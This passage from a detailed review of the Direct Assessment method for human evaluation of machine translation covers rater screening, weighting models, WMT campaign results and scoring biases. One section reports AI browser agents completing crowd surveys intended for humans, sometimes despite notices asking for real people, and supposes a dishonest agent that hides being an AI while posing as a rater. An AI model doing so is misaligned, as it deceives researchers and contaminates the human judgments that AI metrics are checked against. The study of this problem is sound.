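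A rater can pass the adequacy test without understanding the texts. The damaged version is always shorter, so a rater who only compared the lengths of the gray and black texts would tend to mark it down. A program that counted shared words would do even better, because it would give repeat items identical scores, mark down outputs with missing words and give references a perfect 100. Some versions of the method replace words with random ones instead of deleting them. This keeps the length the same, so comparing lengths no longer works, but counting shared words still would.

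Raters can also fail without being careless. In *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) examined the crowd ratings from WMT's 2016 trial of DA. They estimated each translation's quality by averaging the standardised scores of raters who had passed, then measured how closely each rater's scores correlated with those estimates. The raters who passed were more accurate on average, and very few inaccurate ones got through. But among raters with a correlation above 0.6, about a third had failed. The researchers attribute this to the small number of pairs, which gives the test little power to recognise a good rater.

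The results were worst for Turkish-to-English, where 67.58% of the 256 raters failed and the test poorly separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones. Some of those who passed may have had correlations as low as 0.2, yet their ratings counted as much as anyone else's.

Mathur and colleagues treated the average score of the passing raters as the right answer. This gives each passing rater a small advantage, because the average includes their own scores. It also makes the finding about rejected raters stronger, because they agreed with an average that excluded them. The comparison can't reveal errors that the passing raters share. If most of them overlook mistranslated terms, a rater who catches those terms will look inaccurate.

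### Weighting raters instead of removing them

The obvious fix is to add more degraded pairs, but every extra control item takes the place of a useful rating. Mathur and colleagues instead keep all the raters and estimate how far to trust each one. Their model treats the score r that rater j gives translation i as a random draw from a bell curve:

r ~ Normal(μ + β, 1/τ)

Here μ is the translation's true quality, β is how generous or harsh the rater is, and τ is the rater's precision. The last term, 1/τ, is the variance of the rater's errors, so a high τ means a careful rater. The model estimates all of these together. The control items add the constraints that a degraded item must be worse than its original and that the two copies of a repeated output must be about equally good.

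Once the model has values for β and τ, its best estimate of a translation's quality is

(sum of τ × (r − β) over its raters) / (1 + sum of τ)

The 1 comes from the model's starting assumption that a translation is probably about average, which matters less as ratings accumulate. Suppose that, after correcting for generosity, a careful rater with τ = 4 gives a translation +0.8 and a careless one with τ = 1 gives it −0.4. The plain average is +0.2, while the weighted estimate is (3.2 − 0.4) / 6, or about +0.47, which is closer to the careful rater's score. Someone who clicks at random would have a τ near zero, so their ratings would hardly count and nobody would have to decide whether to remove them.

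The researchers tested this on 560 Turkish-to-English translations, each with at least 15 ratings from raters who had passed. With five raters per translation, the model's estimates correlated at 0.72 with the average of those 15 ratings, compared with 0.65 for ordinary mean z-scores.

This is a useful gain, but they chose the dataset because so many of its raters were unskilled, which is where weighting should help most. They also measured scores for single translations rather than system rankings, where averaging over hundreds of ratings already removes much of the noise. The model assumes that a rater's errors follow a single bell curve, so it can fail when they don't. It badly misjudged one rater who gave 0 to every translation in one task and mostly 100s in the rest of their work.

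Mathur and colleagues also proposed replacing all 30 control items with translations of known quality from the previous year. A rater's agreement with the known scores would show how reliable they were, and the shared items would put scores from different years on a common scale. Matching known scores would be a tougher test of skill than spotting missing words, but raters would no longer be judged only on whether they agree with themselves.

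### Correcting raters as they work

A study with only a few expert raters may not be able to remove one. Ali, Lopes Cardoso and Sousa-Silva (2024), in *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings*, had three people rate human translations from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language spoken in Mozambique. Their control items were wrong translations from a machine translation system that handles Emakhuwa badly but produces similar-looking words, which could deceive a rater who was only skimming. The rating tool displayed an emoji that changed with the share of control items the rater had scored above 34, with steps at 25%, 50% and 75%. Raters could see when their ratings were becoming less reliable and correct themselves, and the researchers did not have to discard a day's work afterwards.

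One of the three had a median score above 34 on the control items, and the researchers judged this person less attentive than the others. The same rater also gave fairly high scores to the real translations, so generosity may explain some of the difference. A fixed cut-off can't distinguish inattention from generosity, whereas the original test can, because it compares a rater's scores only with each other. With live feedback, raters who see the emoji change may also learn to recognise the control items and take less care over the rest.

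### Raters who use language models

Language models have made it much easier for crowd workers to automate their work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model to do it.

In a follow-up on Prolific, a rival site aimed at researchers, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested one of DA's own defences, showing text as an image. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* estimates that 27.6% of workers used a language model when they received the abstract as ordinary text, and 21.5% when they received it as an image. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the image alone may have reduced use by less than these estimates suggest. Adding a direct request not to use language models lowered the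 estimate to 15.9%. These figures are from July 2023, and chatbots that read images have since become standard.

By 2025 the two sites differed greatly. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both, with about 50 people on each, and looked for signs of language-model use, such as repeated copying and pasting. They suspected it in 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants, although all had approval rates above 98%. All earned the equivalent of US$15 an hour, nearly twelve times the rate for a DA adequacy task. Pay therefore can't explain the difference between the sites, and the old advice to keep pay low seems to be a response to Mechanical Turk's particular problems more than a general rule for crowd work.

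These studies all involve writing, where a model saves a lot of effort. Dragging a slider is already quick, and consulting a chatbot 100 times would take longer than guessing. Xu and Malkin's survey suggests that workers who use models for writing might simply rate carelessly. It included a multiple-choice question to check that people had understood a paragraph. Current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected model users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin think these people used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. DA's control items should still catch raters who do this.

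Quality-control items would not catch someone who hands over the whole task to an AI agent that operates the browser. A current language model would easily detect that five words were missing and would probably score repeat items more consistently than a person. It would pass the test, and the weighting model would treat it as an unusually precise rater. Researchers use human ratings to decide which automatic metrics to trust, and some of those metrics are language models. If the "human" ratings also came from language models, the comparison would be partly circular.

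In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave their survey to three such agents. When simply asked to fill it out, Perplexity's agent finished in all ten attempts, Claude in five and Gemini in none. A notice asking for real people's opinions stopped Claude in all 30 attempts and Perplexity in 23 of 30. When Perplexity finished a survey that asked whether it was an AI, it almost always disclosed that it was. Adding a notice and a question to a DA task would take little work, but they only help if the agent is honest, and a determined worker could choose one that isn't.

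Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on September 30, 2026. Graham and colleagues had pointed out years earlier that other crowdsourcing sites could host DA, and Prolific is an obvious candidate. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a survey of lawyers and lay people, cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, while AI agents passed in 17% of 240 runs. DA's control items instead test for accurate, consistent scoring, which agents may do better than people.

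## Early experiments on the scale, agreement and system rankings

Graham and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether the ratings left after screening out careless raters improved on the five-point marks and rankings that DA was meant to replace. In 2013 they compared the slider with a five-point scale, in 2014 they used it to measure five years of progress in machine translation, and in a later article they repeated part of WMT's 2012 evaluation. The repeat produced DA's most impressive result, separating more than three times as many pairs of systems as ranking did, but nearly all of that advantage seems to come from a misprint in WMT's tables.

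### The slider against five buttons

For the 2013 scale study, Graham and colleagues sampled 560 translations from WMT 2012 and had Mechanical Turk workers rate their fluency using either the slider or a row of five buttons. Workers responded to the same statement on both scales, so the wording can't explain any difference in consistency.

Kappa needs categories, so the researchers divided the slider into five, four or two bands and counted two scores as agreeing if they fell in the same band. This is crude. With two bands, scores of 49 and 52 disagree, while 52 and 100 agree. They then calculated kappa for all the workers and again for those who passed a strict version of the gap test:

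| Kappa | Five buttons | Slider, 5 bands | Slider, 4 bands | Slider, 2 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a rater, all workers | 0.505 | 0.496 | 0.528 | 0.704 |
| Within a rater, filtered | 0.517 | 0.647 | 0.629 | 0.800 |
| Between raters, all workers | 0.160 | 0.119 | 0.174 | 0.331 |
| Between raters, filtered | 0.084 | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.335 |
| Between raters, all workers, standardised | – | 0.127 | 0.140 | 0.510 |
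| Between raters, filtered and standardised | – | 0.169 | 0.260 | 0.475 |

The slider alone did not make raters more consistent. When its scores were divided into five bands, raters agreed slightly less with themselves and with each other than when they used the buttons. With four bands they agreed slightly more, and Graham and colleagues consider four more natural because the slider is marked at the quarters. But kappas for different numbers of categories are hard to compare. The case for the slider therefore depends on what researchers can do with the scores afterwards.

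Filtering raised agreement within raters by 0.101 when scores were grouped into four bands, the figure in the paper's summary, and by 0.151 with five. Part of this gain is automatic, because the gap test favours raters whose scores for repeat items are close together, and the researchers measured agreement within raters on those same items. They had themselves objected to filtering crowd workers by their agreement with experts because it raises agreement by design. Filtering raised agreement *between* raters, which the test doesn't select for, by at most 0.010.

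With scores grouped into two bands, standardising improved agreement between raters more than filtering did. The headline gain of 0.144 in kappa compares filtered, standardised scores (0.475) with all workers' raw scores (0.331), and filtering alone contributed only 0.004 of it. Standardising all workers' scores without filtering gave a higher kappa, 0.510. With four bands, standardising alone lowered kappa from 0.174 to 0.140, but filtering and standardising together raised it to 0.260.

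The way kappa was calculated makes these gains harder to interpret. The researchers divided standardised scores into bands by percentile, so that each band held an equal share. They assumed chance agreement of one in five, one in four or one in two, which is about right for equally full bands. Raw scores may bunch in a few bands, which would make the raw kappas too high and understate the benefit of standardising. The filtered results also come from few people, since only 13.1% of workers passed and none of them had rated German.

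The larger experiment with eight versions of the fluency screen gives a steadier estimate. With a more lenient test, Graham and colleagues found two-band kappas of 0.68 within raters and 0.37 between them. The between-rater figure is close to the scale study's 0.335. In that study, two raters who had passed put a translation in the same half of the slider 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

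Filtering changed the order of the systems only modestly. In one ranking from the scale study, based on an average of 55 translations per system, filtering left the top system and the bottom three in place and mostly reshuffled the middle.

### Five years of progress

Slider scores should also allow comparisons between systems that never competed against each other. In 2014, Graham and colleagues used slider scores to estimate how much machine translation had improved between 2007 and 2012. They took the best system from each year for seven language pairs: German, French and Spanish in both directions with English, and Czech-to-English. Close to a thousand workers supplied more than 220,000 ratings, and the researchers kept about 140,000 of them.

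The difficulty was that each system had translated only its own year's test texts. If the 2012 texts were harder, a better system could get a lower score. The researchers therefore had a single current system translate both sets of texts, and used the difference in its scores as a correction:

gain = (best 2012 system − best 2007 system) + (current system on 2007 texts − current system on 2012 texts)

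Raters saw all four kinds of output mixed together in the same tasks. Averaged over the seven language pairs, the results were:

| Mean raw score | Best 2007 system | Best 2012 system | Current system, 2007 texts | Current system, 2012 texts | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 53.5 | 58.0 | 64.1 | 58.2 | 10.4 |
| Adequacy | 54.0 | 56.0 | 65.0 | 56.7 | 10.3 |

Most of the gain of about 10 points comes from the correction. For adequacy, the winning systems' scores rose by 2.0 points, and the other 8.3 points come from the current system scoring lower on the 2012 texts than on the 2007 texts. The current system was 11.0 points ahead of the best 2007 system but only 0.7 points ahead of the best 2012 system.

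This gain is too large to be due to chance. Comparing the raw gains with the standardised ones suggests that a typical rater's scores had a standard deviation of roughly 30 points. Each adequacy mean is based on at least 10,000 ratings, so the standard error of the overall gain should be about half a point.

The correction is less certain because it assumes that the change in difficulty affected the current system as much as it would have affected the older ones. This assumption fails if the current system had an unfair advantage on the 2007 texts, for example because they were in its training data. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2012), in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, raise a similar worry about commercial systems, which might have learned from the online news that supplied some of the reference translations.

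For Czech-to-English, the current system's BLEU score on the 2007 texts was 52.3, about twice the 25.1 of that year's best system. On the 2012 texts it scored 25.0, only slightly above the 22.4 of that year's best system. Rapid progress between 2007 and 2012 would produce this pattern, but so would a current system that had memorised some of the 2007 texts. Czech-to-English had by far the largest estimated gains, at 22.1 points for fluency and 20.6 for adequacy.

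For Spanish-to-English, the 2012 winner scored 3.3 points lower on adequacy than the 2007 winner, but the correction turned this into an estimated gain of 7.8 points. English-to-German improved least, gaining 2.9 points in adequacy and none in fluency. Graham and colleagues found that automatic metrics also indicated progress, with an average gain of 13.5 points on BLEU. However, they applied the same correction to the metrics, so the agreement is not a test of the assumption behind the correction.

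### Repeating the 2012 evaluation

Graham and colleagues tested DA against ranking most directly by collecting new ratings for all 12 Spanish-to-English and 11 English-to-Spanish systems from WMT 2012. They gathered about 82,000 adequacy ratings, of which they kept 41,000, and about 62,000 fluency ratings, of which they kept 36,000.

With roughly 1,300 to 1,500 adequacy ratings per system, one system in each translation direction was significantly better than all the others, whereas WMT's rankings had not produced an outright winner in either direction. For Spanish-to-English, 300 ratings per system were enough to separate the better systems from those in the middle and at the bottom.

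DA had used more judgments than WMT, so the researchers repeated the analysis with equal numbers, 475 per system for Spanish-to-English and 670 for English-to-Spanish. They reported significant differences in 69.7% of Spanish-to-English system pairs with DA and 19.7% with ranking. For English-to-Spanish, the figures were 65.5% and 16.4%.

### A probable misprint

The ranking figures appear to be far too low. Callison-Burch and colleagues published a table of every pair of systems in which, according to its printed key, a star means p ≤ 0.10, a dagger means p ≤ 0.05 and a double dagger means p ≤ 0.01. Of the Spanish-to-English pairs, 13 of 66 (19.7%) have a dagger or double dagger, as do 9 of 55 (16.4%) for English-to-Spanish. Double daggers alone appear on 4 and 3 pairs, which match the 6.1% and 5.5% that Graham and colleagues report for ranking at the 0.01 level.

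But the stars are on the largest differences. One Spanish-to-English system beat another by 77% to 14% and got a star, while a win by 53% to 38% got a double dagger. The key must have the star and the double dagger swapped. Anyone who followed it would leave out most of the clearest differences, as Graham and colleagues seem to have done.

Reversing the key changes the comparison completely:

| Pairs with a significant difference | Spanish-to-English (of 66) | English-to-Spanish (of 55) |
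|---|---|---|
| DA, one-sided p < 0.05 | 46 (69.7%) | 36 (65.5%) |
| Ranking, as Graham and colleagues report it | 13 (19.7%) | 9 (16.4%) |
| Ranking, key reversed, p ≤ 0.05 | 40 (60.6%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Ranking, key reversed, p ≤ 0.10 | 44 (66.7%) | 36 (65.5%) |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison. DA's tests were one-sided, and a one-sided test at 0.05 is as lenient as a two-sided test at 0.10. WMT's tests look two-sided, because a win by 50% to 37% got only the weakest significance mark. On that basis, DA separated two more pairs of systems than ranking did for Spanish-to-English, and the same number for English-to-Spanish.

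An independent analysis of the 2012 data supports the higher ranking figures. Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, built a simulation and adjusted it to match how many pairs of systems the real rankings had separated at the 0.05 level. For 12 systems about as close in quality as the Spanish-to-English ones, separating half of the pairs takes roughly 5,000 to 7,000 pairwise comparisons, and separating 70% takes 15,000 to 25,000. WMT had about 9,800 comparisons for Spanish-to-English, excluding ties, so Koehn's estimates imply that around 60% of the pairs could be separated, far more than 20%.

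DA may still have had a small advantage at the stricter 0.01 level, where it separated 37 Spanish-to-English and 29 English-to-Spanish pairs. The rankings separated 31 and 27 with the key reversed, although a two-sided test makes that standard harder to meet. Neither difference is close to the nine- or tenfold advantage that Graham and colleagues report at this level.

The two methods also used different statistical tests. WMT's sign test, unlike DA's Wilcoxon test, counts how often one system beat the other on the same sentence. Even with the right key, a difference of a few pairs could therefore come from the choice of test rather than the slider.

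### What counts as an equal number of judgments?

WMT's 475 judgments per system are rank labels, one for each output on a screen of five. Graham and colleagues reasoned that someone ranking five outputs probably reads each of them twice, so the ten comparisons from one screen take about as much effort as ten slider ratings. By that reasoning, 475 rank labels take as much effort as about 950 slider ratings, and DA got only half the ratings that equal effort would allow.

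The assumption about reading is a guess, however, and the timings don't clearly support it. Graham and colleagues report that a ranking judgment for Spanish-to-English took twice as long as DA's 25.5 seconds for adequacy. But Callison-Burch and colleagues report 336 hours of usable work for 61,695 rank labels across all the language pairs, or about 20 seconds per label. In 2014, Graham and colleagues also put WMT's ranking at about 20 seconds per label. If that average is closer to the truth for Spanish-to-English, a rank label took less time than an adequacy rating.

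Graham and colleagues also don't specify whether they broke ties on adequacy with fluency scores in the equal-numbers comparison, as they normally do. If they did, DA's result used 475 ratings of each kind per system, and there were two chances to find a difference between each pair of systems, which raises the risk of finding false differences.

Discarded work adds to the effort. The researchers kept only about 35% of the Spanish-to-English adequacy ratings, so they had to collect nearly 1,360 per system to get 475 usable ones. WMT also discarded some crowd work that year, which its 336 hours don't include.

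The choice of language pairs may also have favored DA, and ranking might have done better against it on other languages. Agreement between WMT's raters in 2012 was lowest for English-to-Spanish, with a kappa of 0.176, and was 0.222 for Spanish-to-English, compared with 0.284 overall.

### The price

Graham and colleagues quote a cost of US$40 per system, which is, if anything, too high judging from their own task counts. They paid US$0.90 each for 410 Spanish-to-English adequacy tasks, or about US$31 for each of the 12 systems before Amazon's fee. The fluency tasks add about US$11. The 2014 study cost about US$30 per system.

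These prices depend on very low pay. At US$15 an hour, the same adequacy tasks would cost about US$360 per system, assuming all the paid workers took as long as those who passed. WMT got many of its rankings from researchers who worked for free, so DA didn't necessarily save the organisers money.

### Are the differences real?

A method can produce many significant differences and still rank the systems wrongly, for instance if its raters share a preference for the reference's wording. Neither evaluation had a known correct ranking to check against.

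Agreement between the two methods is therefore more informative than the number of differences. Both methods ranked the systems in a similar order overall. For Spanish-to-English, Graham and colleagues found one conflict. WMT's raters significantly preferred System D to System B, but DA showed no difference in adequacy and gave System B a higher fluency score. For English-to-Spanish, DA did not confirm three of WMT's results. All four cases involve systems with close adequacy scores.

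This is good evidence that crowd workers who can't see the source can largely reproduce a ranking made by people who can, many of them researchers. It is weaker evidence for DA's finer distinctions, because where DA showed a difference that the rankings did not, the rankings can't confirm it.

Both groups saw the same reference translations, so faulty ones, like the Czech reference about the Slovenian tunnel, could also have misled them in the same way. Callison-Burch and colleagues noticed errors in the 2012 set. In one French sentence, a concrete crash barrier had become a "planche de béton" (concrete plank).

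## Results from annual campaigns and company use

DA's designers ran the early experiments under conditions they chose. WMT's yearly campaigns tested the method in ordinary use, with dozens of systems, many languages and a deadline. The campaigns produced far more ratings than the experiments, but the evidence is observational. The organisers often changed the raters, the rating screen and the choice of texts in the same year, so a difference between two years' results rarely has one clear cause.

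### The 2016 trial

In 2016, relative ranking was still WMT's official method, and the organisers ran DA beside it for seven language pairs. As Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, explain, researchers from 33 groups did the ranking, with the source and a reference on the screen. Mechanical Turk workers did the DA ratings and saw only the reference. The two sets of system scores were still very similar:

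| Language pair | Systems | Correlation between DA and ranking | Adequacy ratings collected | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech-to-English | 6 | 0.997 | 30,000 | 56.0% |
| Finnish-to-English | 9 | 0.996 | 63,040 | 47.7% |
| Turkish-to-English | 9 | 0.988 | 48,640 | 37.8% |
| English-to-Russian | 12 | 0.975 | 38,160 | 41.7% |
| German-to-English | 10 | 0.964 | 68,800 | 49.1% |
| Russian-to-English | 10 | 0.961 | 64,960 | 57.0% |
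| Romanian-to-English | 7 | 0.920 | 27,920 | 57.3% |

Quality control removed about half of the ratings. The organisers kept 168,000 of 341,520 adequacy ratings and 57,120 of 130,720 fluency ratings. For adequacy, 735 of 1,307 workers passed quality control.

These are Pearson correlations, which equal 1 when plotting one score against the other gives a rising straight line. One very bad system can raise them, because both methods will score it far below the rest. Russian-to-English had such a system, and without it the published scores of the other nine correlate at only about 0.78. Czech-to-English also had one, but the scores of its other five systems still correlate at about 0.98. Rankings can also agree closely when the correlation is lower. Romanian-to-English has the lowest correlation in the table, yet only its bottom two systems swapped places.

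The largest disagreement in Russian-to-English was over a rule-based system from the company PROMT, which came ninth of ten in the ranking but fifth on DA adequacy. That put it just above a neural system from the University of Edinburgh that the ranking had placed in the top cluster. Fluency may explain the difference, since Edinburgh's system had the highest fluency score of the ten and PROMT's had the second lowest. Someone ranking whole translations can consider fluency, but the adequacy question leaves it out. Such cases became harder to spot after WMT stopped collecting fluency ratings in 2017.

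The trial gave less clear evidence on which method separates systems better. For the official ranking, the organisers resampled the comparisons 1,000 times and recalculated the order each time. They ignored the most extreme 5% of each system's positions and put systems with overlapping ranges in one cluster. Clusters averaged about two systems, though German-to-English had one with six. In *Direct Assessment*, the slides for a talk at the conference, Graham (2016) reports that DA found almost as many significant differences as ranking did. Ranking had an advantage because when several systems produced the same translation, one judgment counted for all of them, which raised the number of pairwise comparisons by 75%, to 569,287. The DA trial did not reuse ratings this way, so Graham called the comparison unfair.

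Graham also estimated that ranking took about 8 hours of work per system and DA about 2.5. The ranking figure assumes 100 tasks of 5 minutes each, and the DA figure assumes 500 ratings at half an hour per 100. But only 80 of the 100 ratings in a DA task are of system outputs, so 500 useful ratings take a little over 3 hours. If quality control then removes half of the work, the total rises to more than 6 hours, which eliminates most of the time saved. The correlations in the table come from an average of 2,666 accepted ratings per system, so they don't show how well DA would have done with 500.

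DA did save researchers' time, which was the scarcer resource. They had spent a combined 39 days on the 2016 rankings, and crowd workers could now rate all the translations into English. For translations out of English, Graham found enough workers only for Russian, so the participants still had to rate the other language pairs.

### Who rated, and how, after 2017

According to Knowles, WMT adopted DA in 2017 because of the high correlations in the trial. In *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) defended the choice as a good trade-off between effort and reliable distinctions between systems. Research groups still had to give the organisers ratings in proportion to the number of tasks they entered, and Mechanical Turk workers supplied more.

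The arrangements kept changing, as Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe:

| Year | Translation into English | Translation out of English |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Crowd workers and researchers, using a reference | The same, plus a source-based trial for English-to-Czech |
| 2019 | Raters using a reference | Bilingual raters using the source |
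| 2020 | Crowd workers using a reference | Researchers and outside translators using the source |
| 2021 | Crowd workers using a reference | Researchers, paid professionals and workers from Toloka, another crowd platform, using the source |
| 2022 | Crowd workers using a reference, except for Chinese-to-English | Bilingual raters using the source, with DA+SQM |

"Direct Assessment" therefore covered at least two tasks from 2019 onwards. Different people scored a system's German-to-English and English-to-German output, and they compared different texts, so a gap between the scores is weak evidence of which direction the system handles better. Even in 2018, when nearly everyone used references, the wording varied. Mechanical Turk workers saw the usual agreement statement, while researchers, who used the Appraise software, rated how accurately the output conveyed the reference's meaning, from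 "Not at all" to "Perfectly".

Mechanical Turk tasks generally had all three kinds of quality-control item, while the Appraise tasks of 2020 and 2021 had only degraded items. WMT made the degraded items by replacing words with a phrase from elsewhere in the test set, instead of deleting words. The phrase usually reads well on its own, so a rater has to read the whole sentence to notice that it doesn't belong.

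Knowles counted about 292,000 scores of system outputs in the official data for 2018, 348,000 for 2019 and 323,000 for 2020, after quality control. The scores were spread unevenly across language pairs. In 2020, Chinese-to-English systems received an average of 2,035 ratings each, while English-to-German systems received 1,124.

DA+SQM, introduced in 2022, put written descriptions back on the slider. SQM stands for "scalar quality metric", a rating scale from 0 to 6. The slider still gives a score from 0 to 100, but it has seven marks, and four of them have labels:

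| Mark | Position on the slider | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nonsense/No meaning preserved |
| 2 | 33 | Some meaning preserved |
| 4 | 67 | Most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes |
| 6 | 100 | Perfect meaning and grammar |

DA's designers had avoided such labels and kept meaning and fluency separate. The top two labels combine them, so a translation with perfect meaning and clumsy grammar fits none of the four. Knowles and Lo warn that the labels could bring back the disagreements seen with WMT's old five-point scales.

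In 2022, crowd workers on Mechanical Turk still rated most of WMT's translations into English. By then, the organisers of the metrics task had turned to professional translators for three language pairs, because they considered the translators' error marking more reliable than DA. WMT kept DA+SQM as its official method until 2024, when the organisers added error marking to the slider.

### Rankings that depend on the rest of the task

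In 2019 WMT began to show raters whole documents, so that they could judge each sentence in context. Previously the organisers had filled each task with single sentences drawn at random, and almost every task contained every system. Now they drew documents, each translated by one system, until a task had up to 70 segments. Many documents have more than ten segments and many language pairs have ten or more systems, so most tasks could include only some of the systems. In the 2019 English-to-Lithuanian evaluation, for example, one system appeared in 51 tasks, but no other system appeared in more than 31 of those.

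This matters because a z-score measures an output against everything else in the same rater's work. Suppose systems P and Q are equally good and a rater would give either one 60. In one task, two outputs from P appear with two human translations that score 90. In another, two outputs from Q appear with two outputs from a terrible system that score 30:

| Task | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score of a 60 |
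|---|---|---|---|---|
| With P | 60, 60, 90, 90 | 75 | 17.3 | −0.87 |
| With Q | 60, 60, 30, 30 | 45 | 17.3 | +0.87 |

Q now appears far better than P. If both systems had appeared in both tasks, the differences would have cancelled out. Relative ranking had a similar weakness, and avoiding it was one reason for trying DA.

Knowles tested how much this affected WMT's results by recalculating the rankings of 2018–2020 as if certain systems had never taken part. Removing one system should not change the order of the others. In practice it often did:

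| Removed from the data | Sentence tasks: order changed | Sentence tasks: clusters changed | Document tasks: order changed | Document tasks: clusters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Removing ratings also leaves less data, which could make rankings less stable for an unrelated reason. Knowles therefore ran a second simulation that kept all the ratings but divided the scores of the human translations by a number between 1.25 and 10, as if a worse system had taken their place. Rankings from document tasks were again less stable than those from sentence tasks. Rankings from sentence tasks also became less stable as the divisor grew, because even a slight imbalance matters when one system is extremely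 bad.

The sentence and document tasks came from different years and languages, so they aren't perfectly matched. But the gap also appears within the 2020 Mechanical Turk data, where removing the human translations changed the order in all seven document-based rankings and in one of the three sentence-based ones.

Most of the changes were small, such as two neighbouring systems trading places, but occasionally they affected a headline result. In the official 2020 Chinese-to-English results, the winner, VolcTrans, was significantly better than every other system, but it lost that distinction and dropped in rank as the human translations' scores fell. In the English-to-German evaluation, AFRL was slightly ahead of PROMT's system. Dividing the human translations' scores by 1.5 made AFRL significantly better, while dividing them by 2 made PROMT's system significantly better, even though neither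 system's own ratings had changed. That evaluation was unusual in having several human translations, which gave the manipulation more influence.

Documents also differ in difficulty. Knowles found some English-to-Lithuanian documents on which nearly every system scored high and others on which nearly every system scored low, while the human translation scored well on all of them. Suppose two systems both score 80 on an easy article and 60 on a hard one. If the easy article accounts for 60% of the first system's ratings but only 40% of the second's, their means are 72 and 68, a difference due entirely to the mix of documents rated.

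One remedy is to give every rater all the systems' versions of the same text, as WMT did in some tasks in 2018. But raters then read many near-identical sentences and may start comparing them, which DA was supposed to prevent. In 2022 WMT instead drew extracts of about ten consecutive segments and tried to have all systems rated on the same extracts. This deals with unequal difficulty but doesn't guarantee that every task contains the same mix of systems.

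### Many raters, the same 100 segments

Ordinary WMT data rarely show whether two raters agree, because raters seldom score the same texts. In 2022 the organisers had raters in six language pairs score a shared *calibration set* of about 100 segments, in the same order and context, along with their usual tasks. Knowles and Lo used these sets to compare raters directly.

Raters used the slider in very different ways. Among the English-to-Japanese raters, one never gave a score below 52. Another gave almost every segment a score close to 33, 67 or 100, which are three of the marks on the slider. A third used only scores from 83 to 87. In earlier years, when the marks were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, some raters' scores clustered around those marks. Some raters therefore treated the slider as a set of categories, which the designers had hoped to avoid by using a continuous scale.

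Standardising a rater's scores as z-scores shifts and stretches them without changing their pattern. This corrects for the rater who never goes below 52, but the scores of the rater who uses three values still fall into three clusters. For the rater who stayed between 83 and 87, standardising turns one-point differences into large ones.

The raters also disagreed about which translations were better. Knowles and Lo calculated Spearman's correlation for every pair of raters. It compares only the order of their scores, and is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones:

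| Language pair | Raters | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-Czech | 16 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| English-to-Croatian | 13 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Chinese-to-English | 12 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| English-to-Japanese | 17 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| English-to-German | 14 | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| English-to-Chinese | 8 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

These low correlations don't prove that the raters were careless, because if most of the translations are good, there is little real difference in quality to agree on. The same problem lowered kappa for close systems in WMT's rankings. English-to-German fits this explanation. Its median Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to extreme scores, is 0.35, well above the 0.19 in the table. Perhaps the raters recognised the same few bad translations but disagreed about how to order the good ones.

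Most raters scored repeated segments reasonably consistently, with their two scores typically differing by 5 points or less. For some raters, the typical difference was as high as 29 points. Each rater's typical difference was based on at most seven repeats.

A calibration set also offers a better way to standardise scores. For some language pairs, WMT had calculated means separately for each task, as though every task came from a new rater. A rater might give 70 to two outputs, one in a task where their scores average 60 and one in a task where they average 80. With a standard deviation of 20 in both tasks, the z-scores would be +0.5 and −0.5. Knowles and Lo found that the correlation between a rater's raw scores and z-scores was usually above 0.9, but was 0.76 in the worst case. If the organisers instead take each rater's mean and standard deviation from the calibration set, any differences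 in these statistics must come from the raters, because they all scored the same texts.

The drawback of the calibration set is repeated work. The median English-to-Chinese rater went on to score 3,600 more segments, so the set added less than 3% to their work. For English-to-Japanese, the median was 800 more segments, and the set added about 12%. Ten English-to-Czech raters completed the calibration set and did no other tasks.

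### Bad sentences lower the scores of their neighbours

Since the move to documents, quality control has used control documents, in which the software damages some sentences and leaves the others alone. Raters therefore score each undamaged sentence twice, once in the original document and once among damaged neighbours. Knowles and Lo realised that this amounts to a natural experiment on context, because the source text and the scored sentence stay the same and only the surrounding translation changes.

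In the 2022 data, when a repeated sentence came before any damaged sentence, raters scored it 0.26 points higher the second time, on average over 2,378 pairs. When it came after at least one damaged sentence, they scored it 1.9 points lower, on average over 8,924 pairs. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Most often, raters gave the same score both times, so the average drop of 1.9 points reflects larger drops by a minority. In one control document, an English-to-German rater gave a sentence 100 the first time and 67 when it was repeated after three damaged sentences.

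The researchers found the same pattern in the 2019 and 2020 data but not in the 2021 data. In 2022, it was missing for English-to-Japanese. They can't tell whether raters became harsher after seeing nonsense or were reacting to a document that was no longer coherent.

WMT included repeated scores in system averages, so systems that happened to supply more control documents could lose points. The loss is usually small. For example, if a system has 1,000 ordinary ratings and 100 repeats that are each 1.9 points too low, its mean falls by less than 0.2 points. But the repeats add little information, and Knowles and Lo recommend leaving them out.

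### Microsoft's paid raters

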